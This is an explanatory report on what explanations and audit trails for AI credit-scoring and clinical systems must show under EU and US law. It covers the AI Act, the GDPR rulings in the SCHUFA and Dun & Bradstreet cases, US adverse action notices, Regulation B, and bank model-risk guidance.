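# Explainability requirements for AI in finance and healthcare: what explanations and audit trails can and cannot show

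## What are an explanation and an audit trail?

Banks, insurers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which treatment an insurer pays for and which patients may be falling ill. An explanation is an account of why an AI system produced a particular output. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of inputs, system versions, outputs and human actions, which a firm keeps so that someone can later reconstruct a decision. Laws in the European Union and the United States require one or both for many of these uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU law, gives the usual reason, which is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision or prediction, so it can be hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged.

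### A refused loan and a sepsis alert

Suppose Marta applies online for a loan of €12,000. The lender's system gives her 95 points, below the cut-off of 120, and the lender refuses the loan within a minute. An explanation might be that she was using 88% of the limit on her credit cards and had missed a payment eight months earlier. The audit trail would contain her answers on the form, the credit-bureau file as the lender received it, the version number of the scoring system, her score and the cut-off in force that day. It would also record whether an employee looked at the application and, if so, the employee's name.

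Now suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with a similar name, and the bureau has mixed up the two files. The explanation still accurately describes how the system arrived at 95 points. It also lets Marta spot the mistake, since she knows she never missed a payment. The audit trail would show that the error came from the bureau's file, not the lender.

In a hospital, a monitoring system recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every fifteen minutes. At 3:10 a.m., the risk score for a 71-year-old man recovering from bowel surgery crosses the alert threshold. An explanation beside the alert might list a rising heart rate, falling blood pressure and a blood culture ordered at 2:50. Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, so the alert may only reflect what staff already suspected. The audit trail would contain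 the readings and their times, the system version, the risk score, when the alert appeared, when a nurse opened it and what the nurse did next. If the man dies and his family sues, those times may well matter more than the list of factors.

### Systems and their outputs

Most of this work uses one of four kinds of system. A points scorecard gives a fixed number of points for each of an applicant's answers and compares the total with a cut-off. An ensemble of decision trees adds up or averages the results of hundreds or thousands of small flow charts of yes-or-no questions. A neural network for images, such as chest X-rays, turns pixel values into a diagnosis or a probability through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of numerical weights learned from labelled images. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Given a loan file or a patient's notes,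 it can write a recommendation and reasons for it, both by predicting text.

Each of these produces a recommendation: a score, ranking, diagnosis or proposed action on which a person or firm may act. The decision is the act itself, such as sending the refusal letter or starting the antibiotic drip, and a person or an institution is accountable for it. In Marta's case, only a line of software that compares 95 with 120 separates the recommendation from the decision, while on the ward a nurse and a doctor stand between them.

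If Marta's lender uses a scorecard, anyone can work out her result by hand. A scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning one whose own structure a person can read and follow. Even so, naming the main reason for her score requires choosing what to compare it with. Say she gets 40 points for the age of her bank account, 35 for income, 5 out of a possible 55 for card use and 15 out of a possible 60 for payment history. Compared with the maximum, she lost 50 points on card use and 45 on payment history, so card use is the main reason. If the average applicant gets 30 for card use and 50 for payment history, she lost 25 and 35 points compared with that applicant, so payment history is the main reason. The point of comparison is called the baseline, and the scorecard doesn't determine which baseline is right.

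Nobody can do this arithmetic by hand for 800 trees or for an image network. People commonly use a post-hoc explanation instead, which a separate method produces after the fact, for instance by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how the output changes. Such an explanation is a claim about the model and can be false. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how closely an explanation matches the way the model produced its output. Faithfulness is hardly an issue for a scorecard, because the explanation is the same sum that produces the score.

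An explanation of one output also differs from a description of the whole model. The lender may find that income matters most across all its applicants, while Marta's income may not have counted against her. A manufacturer can describe in great detail the scans an X-ray system trained on, the hospitals that tested it, and its error rates for men and women without telling a radiologist why it marked this patient's left lung. Explanations of single cases, even a thousand of them, do not amount to a test of the model.

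Explanations of past cases depend on records. If the lender replaces its model in March and Marta complains in April, an explanation computed on the new model describes a calculation that wasn't used to refuse her. To explain the refusal, the lender needs the old version and the data as they were when it made the decision. It can check that it has the right ones by replay, which means running the stored input through the stored version and comparing the result with the recorded output.

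### Who wants an explanation, and what for

Marta needs reasons she can check and act on, so they should be few, plainly worded and about her own data. She may also want to know what would have changed the result. If she had used less than 30% of her card limit, she would have earned the full 55 points for card use and scored 145, which is above the cutoff. This kind of statement is called a counterfactual explanation.

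A nurse or a loan officer instead has to decide, perhaps in half a minute, whether to rely on a particular output for a particular person. A list of factors may help. It may also help to know something that no such list contains, for example that four in five alerts on surgical wards are false.

Validators inside the firm, who test models independently of the people who built them, need a description of the whole model, the training data, the test results and a way to run their own cases. A supervisor, such as a banking authority or a medical-device regulator, looks at a firm or a product more than at a single customer. It needs documents that it can compare across firms and access to individual files of its own choosing. A court examines one past event. It needs a record of what the system produced and what people did at the time, some assurance that nobody has altered that record since,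 and reasons that lawyers can test by questioning a witness.

These needs conflict, so a firm can serve one audience well and leave another with nothing it can use. Two short reasons are enough for Marta, but a validator also needs to know how the factors combine. The validator's file would overwhelm Marta and might expose trade secrets or other customers' data. A lender that publishes its exact points and cut-offs also makes it easier for applicants to distort their answers.

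### Five things to establish

People who ask for an AI recommendation to be "explainable" may want any of five things established:

1. What the system recommended, from which data and in which version. This is a matter of record-keeping, and in principle a firm can get it entirely right.
2. Which factors moved the output. For a scorecard this is arithmetic. For the other systems it usually rests on a post-hoc explanation and on how faithful that explanation is.
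3. Whether the recommendation was correct. Marta never got the loan, so nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it. If the ward treats the man early and he recovers, it may stay unclear whether he was developing sepsis at all.
4. Whether the system treats groups of people fairly. One case cannot settle this. It takes a comparison of refusals or errors across many people, along with data on who belongs to which group.
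5. Whether a human judged the case. A log can show that a nurse opened an alert for nine seconds. What the nurse thought about in those seconds is another matter.

Answering one of these questions often leaves the next unanswered. With the mixed-up bureau file, the lender can answer the first two fully and still have refused the wrong person. The Commission's argument for the AI Act moves from the second question to the fourth, from not knowing why a system reached a result to not knowing whether the result was unfair. The two are connected, since a list of factors can reveal that a postcode is standing in for ethnicity. But a lender can name every factor and still refuse one group far more often than that group's repayment record warrants, and a statistician can detect that pattern without examining how the model works.

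### The EU's high-risk class

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and, short of outright bans, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The duties include automatic logging, and the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on these systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first is under product safety law, which applies if the AI is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the Annex III entries that matter for finance and health, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* discusses examples of them.

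| Use of AI | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness, e.g. for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the credit entry | – |
| Assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Checking claims under a health insurance policy | Not under the insurance entry | – |
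| Judging eligibility for public healthcare services, for a public authority | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Ranking emergency-department patients by priority, without clinical assessment | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices that need outside approval | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in most devices of the lowest risk class | No | – |

An AI system that sets the price of a health insurance policy is high-risk. One that checks whether the policy covers a patient's claim falls outside the insurance entry, even though the Commission concedes that the result may affect how the patient benefits from the cover. A system that a public authority uses to judge who is entitled to healthcare is also high-risk. Software that assesses whether a financial product suits a customer falls outside the credit entry, provided that it plays no part in judging creditworthiness.

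Having a human sign off on the decision does not by itself take an AI system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) count as high-risk a system that only recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit, and a credit agency's score on which another firm bases its lending. They exempt a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This exemption assumes that the handler actually goes back to the reports. The guidelines were published as a draft, and their examples are interpretation, not law.

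A medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body, an independent assessor, has to sign it off. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, this covers roughly Class IIa and above under the EU's device rules, plus most diagnostic tests on samples such as blood. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use are not included, according to Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI*. The same sepsis alert could therefore be high-risk if the hospital bought it from a manufacturer but not if the hospital's own staff built it.

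The dates in the table come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It changes the dates in Article 113 of the Act to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. Lawmakers moved them largely because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. According to the European Parliament note, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the standards being available. Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital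 Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts. The duties will therefore begin on those dates even if the standards are not ready.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender could therefore still be refusing applicants in 2029 with a scoring model from 2026 to which the high-risk duties do not apply.

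Even the 2028 date may change for medicine. The Parliament and Council gave the Commission power to limit particular duties where product law already offers equivalent protection. The medical-device rules are also being reformed separately. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The European Parliament will vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

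## What must a lender tell someone it turns down?

Older laws already entitle a refused applicant to reasons, though the AI Act's duties for credit scoring won't apply for another year. In the United States, a lender must give reasons for every refusal, whatever kind of model it uses. In the EU, the applicant usually has to ask, but is then entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data.

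### The US adverse action notice

A lender that refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a limit must give the customer an adverse action notice, which either states the specific reasons in writing or explains how to get such a statement. This requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, when it extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for since 2011.

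Congress had two main aims in requiring lenders to explain a refusal, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which cites court rulings and a Senate report. The first was to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. The second was to give customers reasons they could use to improve their finances or get a mistake corrected. In the US, Marta's notice would serve the second aim by pointing her to the mix-up in her credit file.

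Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for turning an applicant down. The lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score or internal standards. The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even if the applicant may not see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. Under the regulation's official interpretations, for example, a lender whose scoring system counts the age of the applicant's car must write "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason for the refusal.

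However, the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. Someone who reads "age of automobile" may not learn whether the car was too old or too new, or how much its age mattered. Marta's notice could list only "use of card limits" and "payment history", without mentioning that she was using 88% of her limits or that she would have earned full points below 30%. She could probably guess that using less of her limit would help, but a guess about a less familiar factor may well be wrong.

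A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), often applies to the same refusal. If a lender relied on a credit score based on a consumer report, it must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. It can list at most four factors, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries about the person. Insurers, landlords and employers who use consumer reports have the same duty.

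Key factors explain the credit score, but the lender may have refused the loan for another reason. Suppose a credit bureau gives Marta a middling score, mainly because her accounts are new, and the lender turns her down because her income is too low for the loan. The key factors would be accurate but would mislead her about why she was refused. Disclosing them therefore does not by itself meet the lender's duty under ECOA. The FCRA also requires the factors to be listed in order of their effect on the score. Marta's two worst factors changed places depending on the baseline, so the choice of baseline would change the order she sees on such a notice.

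### Two circulars, withdrawn

Regulators wrote most of these rules with scorecards in mind, but in May 2022 the CFPB said in Circular 2022-03 that a lender's duty to explain a refusal is the same for every technology. A lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own model is no defense.

In the circular's first footnote, the CFPB wrote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. So a lender that scores applicants with 800 decision trees and uses a separate method to identify "use of card limits" as a reason for a denial would need evidence that card use actually lowered the score. The bureau didn't specify what evidence would be enough. Taken literally, the footnote bars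 lenders from making credit decisions with any model for which no such evidence is possible.

The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned wording. Regulation B comes with sample forms on which a lender can tick common reasons for a refusal. The bureau said that a lender with an unusual model can't just tick whichever reason comes closest. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" probably won't do, even if the lender thinks the profession matters because it affects future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop probably can't just write "purchasing history". It may have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods.

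The shopping example had a precedent in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission alleged in a complaint that CompuCredit, a card company, had cut customers' credit lines for behaviour such as using their cards at pawn shops and night clubs. The CFPB added that disclosing a factor doesn't make its use lawful.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. The bureau said in its notice (Federal Register, 2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding documents. It did not argue that either circular had misread the law. The National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers, regards the withdrawal as a pause pending review (NCLC, 2025). The statutes, regulations and official interpretations did not change.

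| Requirement | Where it comes from | Status after May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, principal reasons | ECOA and Regulation B | In force |
| "Failed to reach a qualifying score" is not enough | Regulation B | In force |
| Only factors the system actually scored, including odd ones | Official interpretations | In force |
| Ticking the closest box is not enough if it is inaccurate | Comments on the sample forms | In force |
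| Lender must be able to validate post-hoc explanations | Footnote to Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn |
| "Insufficient projected income" is probably too vague when the reason is a profession | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn |

The circulars were never binding and mostly quoted rules that are, so their withdrawal matters less in practice than it may seem. A borrower's lawyer can still argue that a lender doesn't "accurately describe" a factor if the lender has never checked the method that produced that factor. But the CFPB doesn't make that argument in any current document, and it has announced that it won't prioritise cases against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance. Other federal agencies and the states can still bring cases.

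### What a notice cannot show

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply to the same lender. It refuses 200 of the white applicants and 400 of the Black applicants, always because of a short credit history, and gives that reason on all 600 notices. Every notice is true, but even all 600 together wouldn't show that the lender refused Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants, because the notices don't record race and approved applicants don't receive them. Outside home loans, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race, so an analyst usually has to estimate it from names and addresses.

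Until this year, such a gap could be unlawful even if the lender didn't intend it. Under a rule called the effects test, a neutral practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group could break the law unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well with a less unequal practice. Lawyers call claims of this kind "disparate impact" claims. Suppose the lender in the example could replace length of credit history with a record of rent payments and predict defaults just as well, while refusing 210 white and 260 Black applicants. That would be strong evidence against the first model. Someone would have to build the second model and compare the two to find this evidence, because a list of reasons for refusals wouldn't show whether a less unequal model could predict defaults as well.

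In April 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. In the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau argues mainly from the wording of the Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under some anti-discrimination laws, looking in particular for language about the effects of a practice. ECOA contains no such language, and the Court has never decided whether the Act permits these claims. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, took the effects test from the House and Senate reports on the 1976 amendments.

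Critics consider those reports good evidence of what Congress wanted. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* also points out that regulators of both parties applied the effects test for almost fifty years, during which Congress amended the Act without removing the test. NCLC's argument from the Act's wording seems weaker. It notes that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, much like the employment law under which the Supreme Court first accepted the effects test. But that law also covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee, and ECOA has no equivalent phrase. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a lending-industry blog, says the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau.

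The new rule still forbids neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, if it intends to favour or disadvantage people because of that trait. Intent is an awkward test for a model that learns from data, because its predictions of default may rely on neighbourhood and so closely track race without anyone at the lender having planned it. Under the new wording, this seems lawful under ECOA unless someone can show that the lender knew and kept the factor for that reason. An accurate notice might name the neighbourhood as a factor, which would give an applicant who suspects discrimination a lead to investigate.

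Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs, reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The rule doesn't change the duty to send adverse action notices. People can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under the laws of some states.

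Massachusetts had already brought such a case against Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, which agreed in July 2025 to pay the state $2.5 million. Earnest used AI underwriting models to decide who could get a loan, on what terms and at what price, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The company had failed to mitigate the risk that these models would harm non-white and non-citizen borrowers, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025).

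Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* shows that the allegations also covered manual underwriting. One concerned the cohort default rate, which is the share of a college's former borrowers who default on their student loans. If a lender counts this rate against applicants, a graduate with a clean credit record can lose points because other former students defaulted. An accurate notice would list her college's default rate as a reason. It wouldn't show whether Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have attended colleges with high rates, or how many of them the lender had refused. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), the state also objected to "knockout rules", which automatically reject an application because of a single fact.

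No court ruled on the case, because the parties settled it through an assurance of discontinuance, a formal undertaking that takes the place of a court order. Beyond better notices, the settlement requires Earnest to set up a detailed governance structure for its models. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) reports that the company must also take steps to reduce the risk of unfair lending and give regular updates on its compliance. Because the case rested on state law, the CFPB's change to Regulation B doesn't prevent Massachusetts from bringing a similar one.

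### Automated decisions under the GDPR

In the EU, the right to reasons comes mainly from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a firm relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

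Article 15(1)(h) also requires the firm, on request, to disclose that it uses this kind of automated decision-making, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain its significance and expected consequences for the person. Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision or only to a general description of the system.

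Another dispute was over who owes the applicant information when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions. But a lender generally can't explain a score it has bought, so if SCHUFA were right, the applicant would have had nobody to ask. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. It's less clear whether Article 22 covers a score that a loan officer treats as one consideration among several.

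### The refusal of a €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the larger argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her finances automatically and judged them not good enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that this would force it to reveal a trade secret. It had told CK what her score was and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the score had been produced. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing more, and the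 City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough.

CK sued again to get the ruling enforced. The Vienna administrative court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to hand over. The expert's list included the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the information was accurate.

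By then there was good reason to check what Dun & Bradstreet had told CK. The information she received, including her score, showed that she had very good credit, yet the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw this as a clear sign that the company's information was factually wrong. If so, Dun & Bradstreet had explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

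The Court of Justice decided that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation. The firm must give a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in reaching the result. The person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. The firm must do this even if its system is complicated. If the score CK had received differed from the real one, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

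Neither a formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough, since most people could not understand either. This is sensible in CK's case, but she could give a formula to a mathematician, who could enter her data and check whether it produced her score. With a plain summary, she largely has to trust the agency.

The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation goes further than a US notice, which can name a factor without indicating whether a higher or lower value would have helped. Marta would learn how much she had to cut her card use to get the loan. CK might get less practical help, since the expert's examples of her data were date of birth, address and sex, and she can't change her age. But if she learned that a man with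 otherwise identical data would have got the contract, she would have a strong reason to contest the refusal.

The judgment doesn't fully resolve the Vienna court's worry that a firm could simply give false information. CK can check her personal data under the general right of access, and a firm breaks the law if it explains something other than the procedure "actually applied". But she only had grounds for suspicion because the agency said her credit was very good, which was implausible when she had been refused a €10 contract. If the agency had told her that she scored badly because she'd moved house too often, she might have believed it whether or not it was true.

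The court's answer on trade secrets offers a partial remedy. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake. Instead, a firm that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant gets to see. This gives someone outside the company a chance to compare the explanation with the actual calculation, provided the company has kept the version it used. The applicant also has to be determined enough to pursue the matter, as CK was in a case that began before October 2019 over a contract worth €120 a year.

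### When a human makes the decision

These GDPR rights apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer considers Marta's 95 points and refuses her, the lender can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act covers that situation as well. It applies when a firm bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the firm for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so Marta would ask her lender, not the company that built the scoring software. Article 86 only applies where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

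The starting date of the right in Article 86 is open to argument. The Digital Omnibus on AI, as the Commission proposed it in November 2025, would delay the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the main duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, so one could argue that the right already applies. But the right depends on there being a high-risk system, and the provision that makes the uses in Annex III high-risk is in Chapter III. It would be odd for the right to apply before the classification it depends on. The more natural reading is that Article 86 has no practical effect on credit scoring before 2 December 2027, and an applicant would be unwise to count on it earlier. Even after that date, a lender with an older, unchanged model could argue that the Act's exemption for existing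 systems covers Article 86 too.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit may help consumers more. When a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a human makes the final decision, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, comment on it and request a review. The directive set 20 November 2026 as the date for national laws to take effect.

Article 22 itself may change. In a separate proposal in November 2025, the Commission suggested rewriting it as a list of conditions under which firms may make automated decisions, instead of a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would settle a long-running dispute in favour of lenders, since their employees are able to assess loan applications.

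The UK has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 in British law. The Act generally permits significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits where they involve sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about such decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and provide a human to intervene on request. A British lender that uses software alone to refuse a loan no longer has to show that automation was necessary for the contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's consent.

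## What must financial firms be able to explain to supervisors and clients?

A refusal notice concerns one applicant, but bank supervisors care about the model behind all the refusals, because a model that misjudges risk across a whole loan book can endanger the bank. Investment clients need to know why a product suits them.

### Model risk management, step by step

Model risk management is a bank's process for testing, approving, documenting and monitoring its models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described it in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7, and authorities in several other countries have published similar guidelines. In *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues found that most of these guidelines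 don't mention explainability, but that it is implicit at nearly every step.

Suppose Marta's lender is a large bank that wants to replace its scorecard with a model made of 800 decision trees. The bank first adds the model to its inventory, a register of all its models, and rates its risk based on how much money is at stake, what the model is used for and how complex it is. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) counts poor explainability as a source of complexity. A higher rating brings stricter checks, so explainability matters most for the models that lack it, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic.

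The developers then assemble evidence that the model suits its purpose. They write down what it should predict, why they chose the data and the method, and how well it predicts for applicants outside its training data, including some from a later period. They also have to defend its assumptions, which they can do line by line with a scorecard. For example, people close to their card limits get fewer points because they have less room to absorb a lost job. Nobody chose the thousands of thresholds in the trees, so the developers can only check afterwards whether the model treats card use sensibly.

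Next, the bank's independent validators examine whether the model's design makes sense, which supervisors call "conceptual soundness", and compare its predictions with outcomes. They can make this comparison without knowing how the model works. If it predicts that 3% of a group will default and 7% do, it is wrong, even if the bank can explain it clearly. But defaults take a year or two to show up, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted. Until outcomes are known, the validators depend on understanding the model. They might discover that it favours people with no recorded income, because in the old data these were mostly long-standing customers whose income the bank had never needed to ask about. The model would do well on the old data but badly once the bank began lending to new customers.

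Once the model is running, the bank monitors changes in applicants, products and results. Explanations help it trace faults. If average scores fall by 12 points in a week, a breakdown by input may show that almost all the fall comes from one credit-bureau field whose format changed on Monday. SR 11-7 also called for staff who used a model to question its assumptions when the results made no sense.

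Documentation accompanies every step, and SR 11-7 called for enough detail that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it worked, its assumptions and its limits.

These requirements are harder to meet when a bank has bought the model, since the seller may keep the code and training data secret. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. SR 11-7 allowed banks in this position to rely more on testing how the results respond to changed inputs and on comparing the model with others. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it.

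### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or puts itself in danger.

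The agencies still hold that "effective model use depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations", but they are more relaxed about how a bank gets that understanding. They write that for some models it may be more practical to skip the theory and use other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". They don't specify which measures or how reliable these have to be. In their short passage on documentation, they no longer ask for a file that an outsider could follow. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that came with the guidance, also withdrew a handbook booklet under which examiners were to check whether a bank's risk ratings took explainability into account.

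The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". That includes the 800-tree model, but probably not a scorecard whose points a loan manager picked from experience. The agencies exclude generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". So if the bank had a language model read Marta's file and recommend a refusal, the guidance wouldn't apply to the system that is hardest to explain. Each bank is to work out suitable controls for such systems itself. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to resolve many of their concerns about AI alone.

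The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information on how banks use AI, including the kinds of AI they had left out. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy briefing from 9 July, describes this request as still planned. The agencies don't seem to have issued it as of early December.

Meanwhile, the OCC published a framework for examiners on its own on 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the current administration's term for AI. It mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance omits, including their use in credit decisions. It suggests grading each use by the possible consequences, how much the bank lets the system do and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an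 advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

Explainability is one of about ten factors in that grade, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework isn't binding either, and it doesn't change a bank's other legal duties.

Smaller banks mostly answer to state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks. In September the states' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Three federal regulators have also asked large banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). A bank that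 can't answer such questions may not have broken any AI rule, but we expect the rest of its examination to go less smoothly.

### Less explanation in return for safeguards

The Financial Stability Institute's paper makes the fullest official case for relaxing explainability requirements. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues begin by observing that existing guidelines, read strictly, rule out some models altogether. Nobody can conclusively trace the output of a deep neural network to combinations of its inputs, and the methods for trying to do so can be inaccurate or unstable. If such a model predicts defaults much better than a simple one, banning it leaves the bank with a less accurate picture of its own risks.

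They suggest that a bank should first have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones under a variety of conditions. If the complex model performs "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could waive part of the explainability standard, provided the shortfall is limited and the bank adds safeguards. These might include frequent tests that the model's results are stable, closer monitoring, human oversight, and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations.

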